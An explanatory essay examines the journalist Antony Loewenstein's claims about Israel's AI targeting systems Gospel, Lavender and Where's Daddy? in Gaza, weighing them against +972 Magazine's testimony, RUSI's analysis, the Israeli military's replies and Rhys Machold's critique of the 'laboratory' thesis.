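# Antony Loewenstein on Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

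## What did the reporting on Gaza reveal, and what had Loewenstein already argued?

Antony Loewenstein is an Australian-German investigative journalist who has written about Israel and the Palestinians since *My Israel Question* (2006), and about private profit from war and detention in *Profits of Doom* (2013) and *Disaster Capitalism* (2015). He lived in East Jerusalem from 2016 to 2020, and in 2023 he published *The Palestine Laboratory*, a book about Israel's export of weapons and surveillance tools. Israel went to war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. When reporters began to describe the software behind the bombing, broadcasters and newspapers asked Loewenstein what it meant. Most of what the public knows about that software comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli reporter who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, and from soldiers who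 spoke to Abraham anonymously.

### Gospel and the shortage of targets

Intelligence officers who had served in earlier Gaza wars told Abraham that the Israeli air force, at a pace of 100 to 200 strikes a day, ran out of targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. It risked running out again in 2023. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an exchange published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, about two days into the war, why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

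Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is software that recommends places to bomb. Abraham described it in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in +972 Magazine on 30 November 2023. According to one source, it processes more intelligence data than tens of thousands of officers could. Its recommendations include private homes where the military believes a member of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, is living. Intelligence staff turn the recommendations into target files. Each file for a private home includes the number of civilians a strike would probably kill, and commanders decide which files the air force may act on by setting a limit on civilian casualties.

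Much of this work seems to take place in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people that the army created in 2019. One member told Abraham that the staff follow a checklist, have no time to look deeply into a target, and feel that their superiors judge them by how many targets they produce. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff before Halevi, had already boasted about the unit to the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023. He said that the army used to produce perhaps 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in the 2021 war the new "machine" produced 100 in a day.

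The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November 2023, compared with between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days in 2014. +972 Magazine offered Gospel as a likely reason for the increase, citing a military statement of 2 November that the software produces targets "at a fast pace". It also named two other causes, both decisions by commanders: wider permission to bomb sites that are not distinctly military, and looser limits on civilian deaths. Faster target production does not explain why the military chose to bomb so many high-rises and public buildings. It classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as "power targets", meaning buildings of this kind whose destruction, according to officers who had planned such strikes in the past, was supposed to turn civilians against Hamas.

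### Lavender and how software learns to score people

Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Lavender became public on 3 April 2024, when Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported that it had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its formal purpose was to find every suspected member of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, down to the lowest ranks. It used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

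No analyst could write a rule for identifying militants from phone records, so the software has to derive one from examples. The military starts with people it already believes to be members and describes each of them with a long list of facts, called features, that a computer can compare. Abraham's examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. The book proposes a machine of this kind but does not list Lavender's actual features. The software then looks for combinations of features that are more common among these people than in the general population, and gives a high score to anyone else who has the same combinations.

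A score therefore measures resemblance. It contains no evidence that the person has done anything, and how useful it is depends on the labels, features and cut-offs that people choose.

If the people labelled as fighters in the training data include some who are not, the software will learn to look for more people like them. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, among them civil defence workers, and that this had troubled the source. The features the software looks for can also mislead, since many ordinary families change phones and addresses in wartime too.

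The cut-off is the score above which a person goes on the list. Imagined figures can show its effect. In a population of one million adults, 30,000 are militants, and the cut-off catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of everyone else. The list then holds 27,000 militants and 19,400 people who are not militants. About 42 percent of the names are wrong, despite the low rate of wrongful flagging, because non-militants heavily outnumber militants. These are not Lavender's figures (the error rate that Abraham's sources gave comes up later, with the question of human oversight), but they show why a percentage means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. Lowering the cut-off lengthens the list and usually increases the share of names that are wrong.

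*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that engineers would normally remove such errors by tuning the model during training, though some will always remain. It also says there was no sign of any process for correcting the model once it was in use.

The newsletter Forever Wars, in *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compares Lavender to earlier American "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people whose movements and contacts looked like those of militants, often without knowing their names. Lavender, by contrast, looks for such patterns in the behaviour of named individuals, and covers almost everyone in a territory.

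### Where's Daddy? and the order of events

Abraham reported that the army preferred to strike marked people at home, usually at night, because intelligence officers found them easiest to locate there. The army used a tool called Where's Daddy? to track their locations. Officers entered names, sometimes copying them in bulk from the lists, and the tool raised an alert when a marked person entered the family home.

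Abraham set out the whole process for the early weeks of the war in six steps:

1. Lavender generates a list of suspected militants.
2. Officers link each person to a family home, with the help of Where's Daddy?.
3. Officers choose a weapon.
4. Commanders authorise a number of civilian deaths.
5. The military estimates how many civilians are in the house.
6. The air force bombs it.

Only the first two steps depend on the widely reported tools. The next two depend on policy, which commanders could have changed without changing the software. The software did not fire weapons itself, and a person could in principle have stopped the process at each stage, though how much that mattered in practice is disputed.

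Gospel's place in this sequence is less clear than many retellings suggest. In the usual summary, which The Conversation also gives, Gospel finds buildings, Lavender finds people, and Where's Daddy? reports when the people reach their buildings. But in November 2023 Abraham's sources said that Gospel itself recommended strikes on the homes of suspected members, which is the job the later investigation assigned to the other two. Perhaps Gospel drew on Lavender's lists, or perhaps the earlier sources used one name for several tools; the published testimony is not enough to tell.

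### How good is the evidence?

Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community spoke to Abraham for the Gospel investigation. Some of what they described, notably the thinking behind power targets, came from earlier wars. The Lavender investigation relies on accounts from six intelligence officers, who had all served in the current war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. Both groups are small, and readers cannot check who the sources are.

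Other evidence supports parts of the testimony. The military confirmed Gospel's existence and purpose in a statement, and Kochavi described the target machine in an interview. For Lavender, Abraham obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre explained a system that learns the features of known Hamas members, ranks other people by their similarity to them and applies a threshold. This closely matches the officers' account of the method. The lecture doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results in October 2023, which is the most important point and the one the military disputes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) discusses a reply in which the military denied that the system is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

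More witnesses have since spoken. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for "collateral damage". According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the two interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The 24 may include some of the earlier thirteen, because the filmmakers say they had already used some of these testimonies in their investigative reports. The same small group of journalists also handled all of the interviews.

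Other researchers have had to work around the same secrecy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, Gospel and a separate tool that monitors evacuations through mobile phone signals. It drew on official statements, press reports, interviews and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, including personal data of Gaza residents. The military has not published Lavender's features, training data or cut-off scores, and no public record connects particular strikes to particular recommendations. Loewenstein and others who interpret these systems therefore rely on testimony about them. Abraham also acknowledged, in the Gospel investigation, that he had no figures for how many militants the strikes on private homes had killed.

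### The argument Loewenstein brought with him

*The Palestine Laboratory* came out in May 2023, months before the war and almost a year before Lavender became public knowledge. Israel has ruled over Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza for more than half a century, and Loewenstein argues that this gives Israeli companies and the military a population on which to test drones, checkpoints, spyware and methods of crowd control, which their competitors lack. Sellers then advertise the equipment as "battle-tested" or "field-tested", the phrase that The Electronic Intifada's *How Israel tests weapons on Palestinians* highlights. The buyers include both democracies and dictatorships, and Loewenstein estimates that Israel has sold to between 125 and 140 countries over five or six decades.

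He also thinks that Israel sells an idea along with the hardware. In an interview for Truthout's *Israel’s Tools of Occupation Are Tested on Palestine and Exported Globally*, he described this as the idea "that you can export occupation", meaning that a government that buys the tools also buys a working example of how to control an unwanted population and get away with it. This part of his thesis is the hardest to measure, and he relied on it most once the war began.

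The book combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. A brochure is enough to show that a company advertises its goods as battle-tested, but showing that use on Palestinians improved the goods, or that buyers paid more because of it, requires evidence from inside companies and procurement offices. A count of buyer countries cannot show which goods had first been used in the occupied territories.

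Others had made similar arguments before Loewenstein. Naomi Klein, the Canadian writer, wrote in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) that Israel's technology sector had turned to homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the conflict with the Palestinians had become a showroom for its products. Jeff Halper, an Israeli anthropologist and activist, went further in *War Against the People* (2015), arguing that Israel uses the occupation to develop methods of "pacification" and to win influence with governments that want them. Loewenstein added reporting from many more countries and gave the argument a much larger audience.

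The book won Australia's Walkley Book Award in 2023, and much of the early attention came from outlets that shared its politics. One of them, Mondoweiss (2023), an American news site critical of Israel, ran an article that July on AI and Israeli rule over Palestinians. The article valued the book mainly for showing how the arms industry creates hype, but it doubted that the technology was as advanced as the marketing implied. It pointed out that Israeli forces in the West Bank had recently resumed firing on crowds from Apache helicopters, as they had twenty years earlier. It also argued that Israeli spyware stood out because Israel licensed its sale, while other states with similar tools kept theirs off the market. If that is right, the book is strongest on marketing and weaker on whether the "laboratory" produces better weapons. Rhys Machold, the scholar who gave the laboratory thesis its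 name, has made a related criticism at greater length.

### His statements on AI targeting

After the Gospel and Lavender investigations, Loewenstein applied this argument to the new systems, mostly in interviews. The exact dates below for 2024 and 2025, except the first, are when he posted the items on his website. He lists the later items in order but without dates.

- **12 January 2024:** published interview, Carnegie Endowment's *Big Brother of the Levant* (2024), on Israel's marketing of surveillance and repression
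- **8 April 2024:** CNN, television interview
- **11 April 2024:** The Electronic Intifada, extended interview
- **21 November 2024:** Middle East Eye, quoted in a news story
- **By early 2025:** AI conference in Helsinki, lecture by video link
- **Early 2025:** Al Jazeera English, documentary series based on the book
- **28 April 2025:** Swedish public radio, interview
- **Between April 2025 and September 2026:** NRC (Netherlands), newspaper interview; The Markaz Review, comments for an article
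- **Autumn 2026:** Haaretz, newspaper interview about *NAZA*
- **Undated:** Al Jazeera, interview on AI in warfare; Computer Says Kill, podcast interview

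## Why does he call Gaza a laboratory for AI targeting, and is that right?

When Loewenstein calls Gaza a laboratory for AI, he means partly that Israel tried out new systems there in a real war. In his own summary of a Swedish radio interview from April 2025, he calls Gaza an "invaluable testing ground". He also thinks the war served as a demonstration for customers. In a November 2025 interview titled *The Palestine Laboratory*, like his book, he told the American journalist Chris Hedges that other countries will want the same targeting system and Israel's advice on how to use it. He added that American cloud companies had also used Gaza as a showcase.

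Loewenstein's only inside testimony that Israel was demonstrating its AI targeting to other countries is a guess by Meron Rapoport, an Israeli journalist whom he credits with helping to break the AI story. Israeli journalists have to submit reports on military and intelligence matters to a censor. Rapoport thinks the censor approved the story partly because the military wanted other countries to see the system and perhaps buy it. This is plausible for Gospel, since the military had announced how fast Gospel produced targets. It is less plausible for Lavender, because the military disputed what the reporters had written about it.

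Loewenstein's larger claim does not depend on the software working well. In *Debating the “Palestine Laboratory”* (2025), a podcast debate with the international relations scholar Rhys Machold for the left-wing American Jewish magazine Jewish Currents, he said that the laboratory was never only about sophisticated technology and that Israel also sells "the concept of getting away with it". He argued that foreign officials admire a state that has kept up the longest occupation of modern times and has now levelled Gaza, without anyone having to answer for it. He allowed that governments do not exactly pay money for this. Killing the wrong people would be a failure in an ordinary weapons test, but Loewenstein told Al Jazeera he expected buyers to see the number of civilian deaths as "a bonus", because they want to know how a state gets away with so many.

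Loewenstein also complains that discussions of AI in war ignore or play down the ideology behind it. He says this in *The dark ideologies behind AI-enabled warfare*, where he introduces his video lecture to a conference in Helsinki. The conference was probably the October 2024 symposium on AI, human rights and warfare that HIIT, a Finnish research institute, describes in *Contestations.AI*.

In his interviews, Loewenstein describes the ideology as partly Israeli and partly foreign. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Dark Technologies*, at the Sydney Writers' Festival in May 2024, he said that Israelis could accept the constant surveillance of Palestinians only if they did not see Palestinians as equals. He told Hedges that far-right parties in Europe and Narendra Modi's government in India admire Israel as an ethnic state, much as Israel and apartheid South Africa once admired each other's racism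 while trading arms. If he is right, fixing Lavender's errors would not address the reasons people built it or the reasons others might want it.

### The failure of 7 October

Loewenstein himself raises the most obvious problem with the laboratory claim. Israel had spent billions on walls and surveillance around Gaza, and Hamas broke through within minutes. In the debate he said this was, in some ways, "the fallacy of the laboratory". He had told the Sydney audience that the breach should logically have ended Israel's reputation as a "startup nation", but that he saw no evidence that many countries had stopped buying from Israel. He told Al Jazeera only that the image had been "dented". In November 2025 he pointed to Western delegations that had visited Israel that month to learn what had gone well and badly in Gaza.

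He gives several reasons why buyers stayed. Reporters who depend on technology companies for access repeat the companies' hype. Arab rulers fear another uprising like the Arab Spring. Some governments hope that ties with Israel will improve their ties with Washington, and some buy Israeli spyware because it seems to work. Only the last reason has much to do with how well the products perform.

A simpler explanation, which he does not offer, is that a buyer might think Israel is good at targeting despite being bad at warning. The equipment around Gaza was supposed to warn of an attack, while Gospel and Lavender were supposed to produce targets once a war had begun. A careful buyer would still worry, since the targeting relied on the same intelligence services that had missed the attack.

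Machold agrees that 7 October badly damaged Israel's image, but he gives a different account of what followed. In *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (Jewish Currents, 2025), published about five weeks before the debate, he treats the talk of AI as an attempt to repair that image. He cites the journalist Sophia Goodfriend, who observed in early 2024 that military spokespeople were again promoting "battle-tested" automated weapons and surveillance, while the army was far from its stated goal of eliminating Hamas.

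Machold also doubts that the buyers are as eager as Loewenstein believes. Journalists had recently published emails between the financier Jeffrey Epstein and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. Machold thought they showed Israelis working hard to push deals on countries such as Mongolia and Côte d'Ivoire. Loewenstein did not answer this point. It is a good one, because we can't tell from export totals whether a country signed a contract because it admired what it saw in Gaza or because a well-connected salesman kept pressing for it.

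### Crude bombs and targeting software

Machold has criticized the laboratory metaphor for years. In *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* (2018), the article that gave the thesis its name, he granted that it had produced powerful insights but argued that critics who use it reinforce misleading ideas at the heart of Israel's settler colonial project. He and Loewenstein both call the war a genocide, and they agree about most of the history.

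He writes in the essay that the destruction of Gaza owed much to old methods, and lists building demolitions, sniper fire, arson, disease and starvation alongside the AI-driven bombing and the drones. He also cites Lebanon, where Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, with American 2,000-pound bombs that levelled a residential block. Most modern air forces could do the same to a place without air defences, and almost any state could blockade an enclave and shoot hungry people. In his view, other states hold back because they lack the weapons, the money and the political will. Israel's real innovation is therefore the political one of securing an endless supply of Western arms and backing.

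Loewenstein largely agreed. He said that mass destruction was the point in Gaza, and that impunity had always been part of what he meant by the laboratory. Machold accepted this, saying that the hard part of killing defenceless people is normally the impunity. Their positions end up close, although Loewenstein gets there by using "laboratory" to mean much more than a place where someone tests technology.

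Machold seems to go too far when he says that the outcome of the carpet bombing is the same with or without AI. An air force with crude bombs still has to decide where to drop them, and in earlier wars Israel ran out of approved targets within weeks. Software that supplies new targets could prolong the bombing and change who dies in it. It is hard to say how much it did so in Gaza, because commanders loosened the bombing rules at the same time.

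### Does talk of AI advertise Israeli industry?

Machold said in the debate that the Israeli state would much prefer people to talk about AI than about the genocide. He made a similar case in *Israel and the Mythologies of Innovation*, on the Californian radio station KPFA. Arielle Angel, the editor of Jewish Currents, objected that the use of AI was still worth reporting. Machold did not deny this, but he was suspicious of how people had used +972 Magazine's investigations to make advanced software the main explanation for the killing.

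His best evidence is that Israel's supporters use the same metaphor as praise. In a Wall Street Journal article from the 1980s, which Loewenstein also quotes in his book, Israeli officials presented their country as a laboratory for American weapons. A 2007 report from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, called Israel's military actions a laboratory for the United States. More recently, the Republican congressman Zach Nunn urged American forces to copy the techniques that Israel is "literally field testing right now". Critics who say that Israel tests its tools on Palestinians are repeating this promotional claim as a condemnation. According to Machold, even Naomi Klein has started to back away from the idea.

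Loewenstein conceded part of this. He said there was "a danger in almost doing Israel's PR for it" by claiming that everyone wants to kill or monitor people the way Israel does because Israel is supposedly the best at it. He was also willing to replace the word "laboratory". But he stood by his underlying claim that many governments admire Israel and want to treat their own minorities similarly.

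The concession is awkward if Rapoport guessed correctly that the military censor let the AI story through as advertising. In that case, anyone who repeated the story without asking whether the software worked helped to spread the advertisement. In Sydney, Loewenstein had criticised journalists for giving up their scepticism in return for access. To avoid spreading the advertisement, they would have to apply that scepticism to alarming claims about Israeli AI as well as admiring ones.

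### Dependence on the West

Most of Machold's essay is about how much Israel relies on its patrons. He puts American aid to Israel since its founding at $174 billion, and American spending on military operations in support of Israel at more than $30 billion over the two years before he wrote. The Merkava tank, a symbol of Israeli engineering, has an American engine, transmission and fire control system. The AI systems need foreign capital and American cloud companies. The United States also vetoed six UN Security Council resolutions that called for a permanent ceasefire.

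Machold thinks the boasting helps to bring in American aid. Israel won the 1967 air war mainly with French planes but credited the victory to its own ingenuity, and American aid rose from $360 million in 1968 to about $2.2 billion in 1973. The 1973 figure is weaker evidence because Israel fought another large war that year and needed emergency help. Still, the pattern would explain why Israeli officials are so keen to talk about AI while the country depends heavily on American bombs.

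Loewenstein answered that Machold focuses too much on the West. If Washington cut off all support, he said, Israel would struggle but would not collapse the next day, and it has been building ties elsewhere, above all with India. Machold thought it would collapse almost immediately. Neither had much evidence, since Washington has never done this, and by the end both agreed that an American president can change Israel's conduct with a phone call. According to Computer Says Maybe's summary of a later interview, Loewenstein also argues that Israel is counting on foreign demand for its products to protect it diplomatically.

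Neither man spelled out the problem this creates for the claim that Israel exports impunity. If Israel escapes punishment because the United States protects it, a government that buys Israeli targeting software does not also get American vetoes, and it could face sanctions for doing exactly what Israel did in Gaza. Loewenstein has a partial answer, since he thinks some countries buy from Israel to get closer to Washington. But those countries would be seeking American protection, and Israel's ties to Washington would matter more to them than what it did in Gaza.

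### Exporters without a laboratory

Machold also asked of Germany, Italy and Spain, "Where are their laboratories?" Germany and Italy rank above Israel among the world's arms exporters and Spain ranks just below it, but none of the three has fought a major war for a long time.

Loewenstein replied that not every arms exporter needs a laboratory. The United States had used Afghanistan and Iraq as laboratories, he said, and both sides were using Ukraine as one, but countries also buy weapons for political reasons or convenience. Israel offers something different from the Italian arms industry, and it increasingly treats arms exports as a key to its long-term economic survival.

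The comparison with Italy shows that a country can sell a lot of weapons without testing them on a captive population. It doesn't show that testing is useless, and Machold himself noted that Israel exports more arms per head than any other country. He would attribute this to a lack of scruples, since Israel will sell to almost anyone who is not an open enemy of the United States.

He also gave examples of exports that had nothing to do with a laboratory. In the 1980s Israel seized rifles from the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon and passed them on to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also sold Central American governments the Arava, an aircraft its own military did not want. Settling the matter would require comparing similar products with and without a combat record to see whether that record raised sales or prices, and neither man offered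 such a comparison.

### What would count against the thesis?

Loewenstein's thesis covers impunity as well as technology, which protects it from its most obvious counterexample, the failure of Israel's technology on 7 October. Israel can sell technology that works, but even after a failure it can sell the example of getting away with its response. The thesis is easier to test one part at a time.

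Gaza was plainly a testing ground in a loose sense, because the military used targeting software there on a very large scale and foreign delegations came to study the war. In an ordinary laboratory, people also learn from their mistakes. The RUSI analysts saw no sign of this with Lavender, though it could be happening in secret. Records of engineers retraining the software on the results of strikes would support this part of Loewenstein's thesis.

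The claim that a combat record attracts buyers would look weak if procurement files showed that governments chose Israeli AI tools for their price, or to help relations with Washington, and cared little about what the tools had done in Gaza.

It is harder to test whether impunity attracts buyers, but if it does, its appeal would probably fade as punishment became more likely. In May 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court sought arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his defence minister, as well as for leaders of Hamas. Loewenstein called this an earthquake. Israel's arms exports still reached a record that year. Perhaps impunity was never the main attraction, or perhaps buyers expected the warrants to have no effect. Arms deals also take a long time to negotiate, so one year's total is a poor guide to how buyers reacted.

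Spain may be a better test. In 2025 it cancelled Israeli contracts worth about a billion dollars, and Loewenstein said it was the first large country he knew of to cut its arms deals so heavily. He welcomed this but feared that countries that had publicly hesitated would quietly return over the following months and years. If they stay away for years while Israel still goes unpunished, impunity is a weaker selling point than he believes. If they return, an order for AI targeting tools would support his argument far better than an order for ordinary missiles.

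## What does he say about human oversight and civilian deaths, and does the evidence bear him out?

Loewenstein says that people barely check the targets that software proposes, that AI has not made war more humane, and that the civilian deaths in Gaza are not mistakes. He tends to make these claims together, but they need different evidence. A hurried check could explain why the air force bombed the wrong man, but not why commanders accepted that bombing an intended target would also kill his children.

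### Twenty seconds a name

Loewenstein described the human check most precisely in his November 2025 interview with Hedges. Hedges suggested that no human made the decision at all, but Loewenstein said that, as far as anyone knew, there was "maybe a 15 to 20 second human interaction", in which someone said yes or no to a target on a screen. He added that nobody had held an open investigation into how the system works. The harsher judgment that there was "no reasonable human oversight" came from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who shared a stage with him in Sydney in May 2024.

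Loewenstein's figure matches the testimony in the Lavender investigation. One officer told Abraham that he normally gave each marked person about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, mainly to check the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. But this check could not detect when a man had been marked by mistake, such as a civil defence worker or someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

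The army began adopting Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. Marijn Hoijtink, a researcher whose comments Utrecht University summarises, objected that this was a single early test and that outsiders cannot verify the result.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten analysts could finish in three working days, but they would need more than 15 months if they spent an hour on each name.

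An error rate of 10 percent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The staff drew their sample from the list, so the percentage applies to the names on it, but the figure is rough. If the sample was 300 names, for example, the true number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

Lavender reportedly listed up to 37,000 people, but the sources did not say that the air force attacked all of them, so neither that figure nor 3,700 is a count of deaths. Some strikes missed the person they were meant for, and many killed relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had never marked. The army also judged what counted as an error by its own definition of a militant, and others might define the term more narrowly.

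Analysts at RUSI suggest three likely reasons for such short reviews: fatigue, pressure to produce targets, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. More time would reduce some of these problems but would not fix bad data. An analyst could study a man's file for an hour and might still not know whether he was at home at the time of the strike. Human Rights Watch warned in *Questions and Answers* (2024) that the tools may increase the risk to civilians because they depend on faulty data and inexact approximations.

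### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects this account, most fully in a statement published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. According to the statement, Gospel suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. A trained analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the harm that particular strike would do to civilians. The IDF says neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target.

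These are rules, while Abraham's sources described what people did. Requiring a human to examine every suggestion does not show that the human examined it well. The military does not give the average length of a review or the share of Lavender's names that analysts rejected. Those figures would be a better answer to Loewenstein than another description of the procedure.

In October 2026 the military said that AI had never independently selected targets, Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. Abraham's sources had not claimed that it had. The officers who spoke to him described people approving the software's choices too quickly. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with the Tel Aviv lecture, in which the head of Unit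 8200's AI centre described roughly such a system. Opinio Juris notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, so the dispute is mostly about how well people checked those targets.

The military argues more convincingly that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting process. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the people interviewed for *NAZA* had all served in the first, without access to the rest. Someone who made an early estimate of the civilians near a target might not know what precautions other officers added later.

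Later stages could catch an unacceptable casualty estimate but seem less likely to catch a wrong name, because the officers there would depend on the intelligence staff to identify the target. Some witnesses say they not only prepared files but also approved strikes. One told Abraham of personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes. An officer in *NAZA* describes listening to families going about their lives and then giving clearance to bomb them.

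Later in the war, defence sources claimed in Ynet's *IDF* that officers had rejected hundreds of proposed targets during the approval stages because of expected harm to civilians or the possible presence of hostages. This is evidence that people could and sometimes did reject targets, but without the number they approved, it is impossible to tell how often. It also provides little evidence about the first weeks of the war, when the 20-second reviews reportedly took place.

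### Has AI made war more humane?

Supporters of military AI argue that it will make targeting more precise and so spare civilians. Loewenstein told Al Jazeera that he had seen "literally no evidence for that". The remark appeared in Salhani's *Did Israel’s overreliance on tech cause October 7 intelligence failure?* on 9 December 2023, nine days after the Gospel investigation and almost four months before the Lavender one. Nobody had yet reported Lavender's error rate or the 20-second reviews, so Loewenstein was not responding to them.

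When he shared the interview on his website, Loewenstein went further and wrote that AI-enabled warfare "does nothing to protect civilians" and does the opposite. Saying that AI makes things worse is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has shown a benefit.

His first claim is well supported. The military says its tools make intelligence analysis more precise and less prone to error, but it doesn't compare strikes that analysts planned with the tools to those they planned without them.

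The second is harder to establish. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) cites Gaza health authorities' count of more than 73,000 Palestinians killed in the war. In Sydney, Loewenstein mentioned an American intelligence estimate that Israel had killed only 35 percent of Hamas's fighters in the first seven months. He said Israel had killed at least 35,000 people by then. These figures make it difficult to call the campaign precise, but they can't show whether officers without the software would have killed fewer civilians under the same orders.

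Walsh said that the present technology would make many more errors than its supporters admit. He said it also changes how countries fight, because leaders may use force more readily when they can kill faster and risk fewer of their own soldiers. As the software improves, the errors might decrease, but leaders could become even more willing to use force.

Under the rules that Abraham's sources described, many families would have been killed even if the software had made no mistakes. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. In the past, it had allowed none when it assassinated low-ranking militants. For a battalion or brigade commander, it reportedly approved more than 100 on several occasions. With a limit of 15, a strike could kill one correctly identified junior fighter and 15 civilians,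 making 94 percent of the dead civilians, and still be within the rules. This is the limit and not an average, but it shows how little the accuracy of the list might matter. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy wiped out entire families.

The choice of bomb also mattered. An officer explained to Abraham why the army used unguided bombs against junior militants: "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". The military says that most of its munitions were guided, and that its aircraft calculate when to release unguided bombs so that they also land accurately. But accuracy doesn't protect a family inside the house being targeted.

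The military also denies that it had fixed allowances. It said in the October 2026 reply that its binding directives never automatically authorised putting a set number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. This wording does not rule out an upper limit. An Israeli commander might have been allowed to accept up to 20 deaths but still had to judge each strike separately. Abraham's sources could then be right about the limit, and the military right that it was not automatic. Publishing the orders from October 2023 would settle the matter.

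In a reply to the New York Times about the first weeks of the war, the IDF acknowledged that it had immediately adjusted its operational regulations, citing the difficulty of the early battles and the danger of further attacks, but this does not confirm the allowances.

Loewenstein is less careful about the number of civilian deaths permitted than about the review times. He told Hedges that after 7 October Israel could justify killing hundreds of civilians to reach an alleged Hamas leader, a member of Hamas, "whoever it may be". Abraham's sources reported numbers above 100 only for senior commanders. The numbers they gave for junior militants were far lower, though still shocking.

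### "It's not mistakes"

The exchange about mistakes came near the end of the Sydney event, after the host asked Walsh how targeting software might work. Walsh began with Project Maven, an American military programme to recognise objects in surveillance footage. Google employees had protested against their company's part in it because they feared it could lead to automated targeting. Walsh said that their fears were now coming true in Gaza, and that such systems "will make mistakes".

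"It's not mistakes," Loewenstein replied, according to the UNSW Centre for Ideas transcript. Walsh immediately conceded, "you're right. They know." Loewenstein called it "willful destruction", and Walsh agreed that the Israelis were "fully aware".

Walsh conceded a point about what the Israeli military knew, a subject on which an AI researcher has no special authority. He did not take back his view of the software, and had no reason to, because Lavender could mark the wrong people while commanders knew that their bombs would kill those living around the targets.

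There is good evidence, including the casualty estimates in the target files, that Israeli forces knew their strikes would kill civilians. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* points out that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day, and concludes that Israeli forces struck each one with the "full knowledge and consent" of human operators. That may overstate how much anyone knew about the targets themselves. But the military says it assesses the expected harm to civilians before every strike, so it can hardly claim that civilian deaths generally surprised it.

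The wrongly marked people are a more difficult case. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds does not know that this particular name is wrong. But if his superiors have told him that one name in ten is wrong, he knows he will approve some wrong names that day. An army that keeps using such a list has accepted the errors in advance, without knowing who will be killed because of them. "Mistake" is too mild a word for that, though "willful" is not quite right either.

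Loewenstein gave two descriptions in Sydney that do not fit together well. He said that "mass killing actually is the point" and named revenge as the main motive, but later spoke of "a conscious decision to not care" whether huge numbers of Palestinians died. Not caring about civilian deaths means accepting them in pursuit of another goal, which is different from seeking them.

### Were the deaths the aim?

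*NAZA* provides the strongest testimony for the view that killing was the aim. Its directors wrote in +972 Magazine that the 24 soldiers' accounts show that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated and intentional. When they asked the officer who had listened to the families why he cleared the strikes, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." They wrote that in many cases the target was not even in the house, and "the killing itself was the point".

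The officer's answer is evidence of how at least one participant understood his orders. The statement about the point of the killing is the directors' own conclusion. Their witnesses seem to have had different motives for speaking. Some felt guilt or shame, while others were proud of their professional work, which makes it less likely that they all set out to condemn the army.

The military responded in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). It complained that the film identifies no particular targets, dates or places and cites no orders or records, so nobody can verify the accounts. This is a fair criticism, though some of the vagueness may be needed to protect the witnesses. The military had not obtained a copy of the film, and relied on press coverage, the directors' statements and a representative who had attended a screening. It also objected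 that the directors treat its estimates of civilian harm as proof of indifference, although international law requires armies to make them. The military is right that the estimates alone prove nothing about motive. Commanders' decisions when the estimates were high matter more, and the two sides disagree about those. Abraham told Reuters that the expected toll could sometimes be 500, while the military says it never approved a strike expected to kill anything close to that many civilians.

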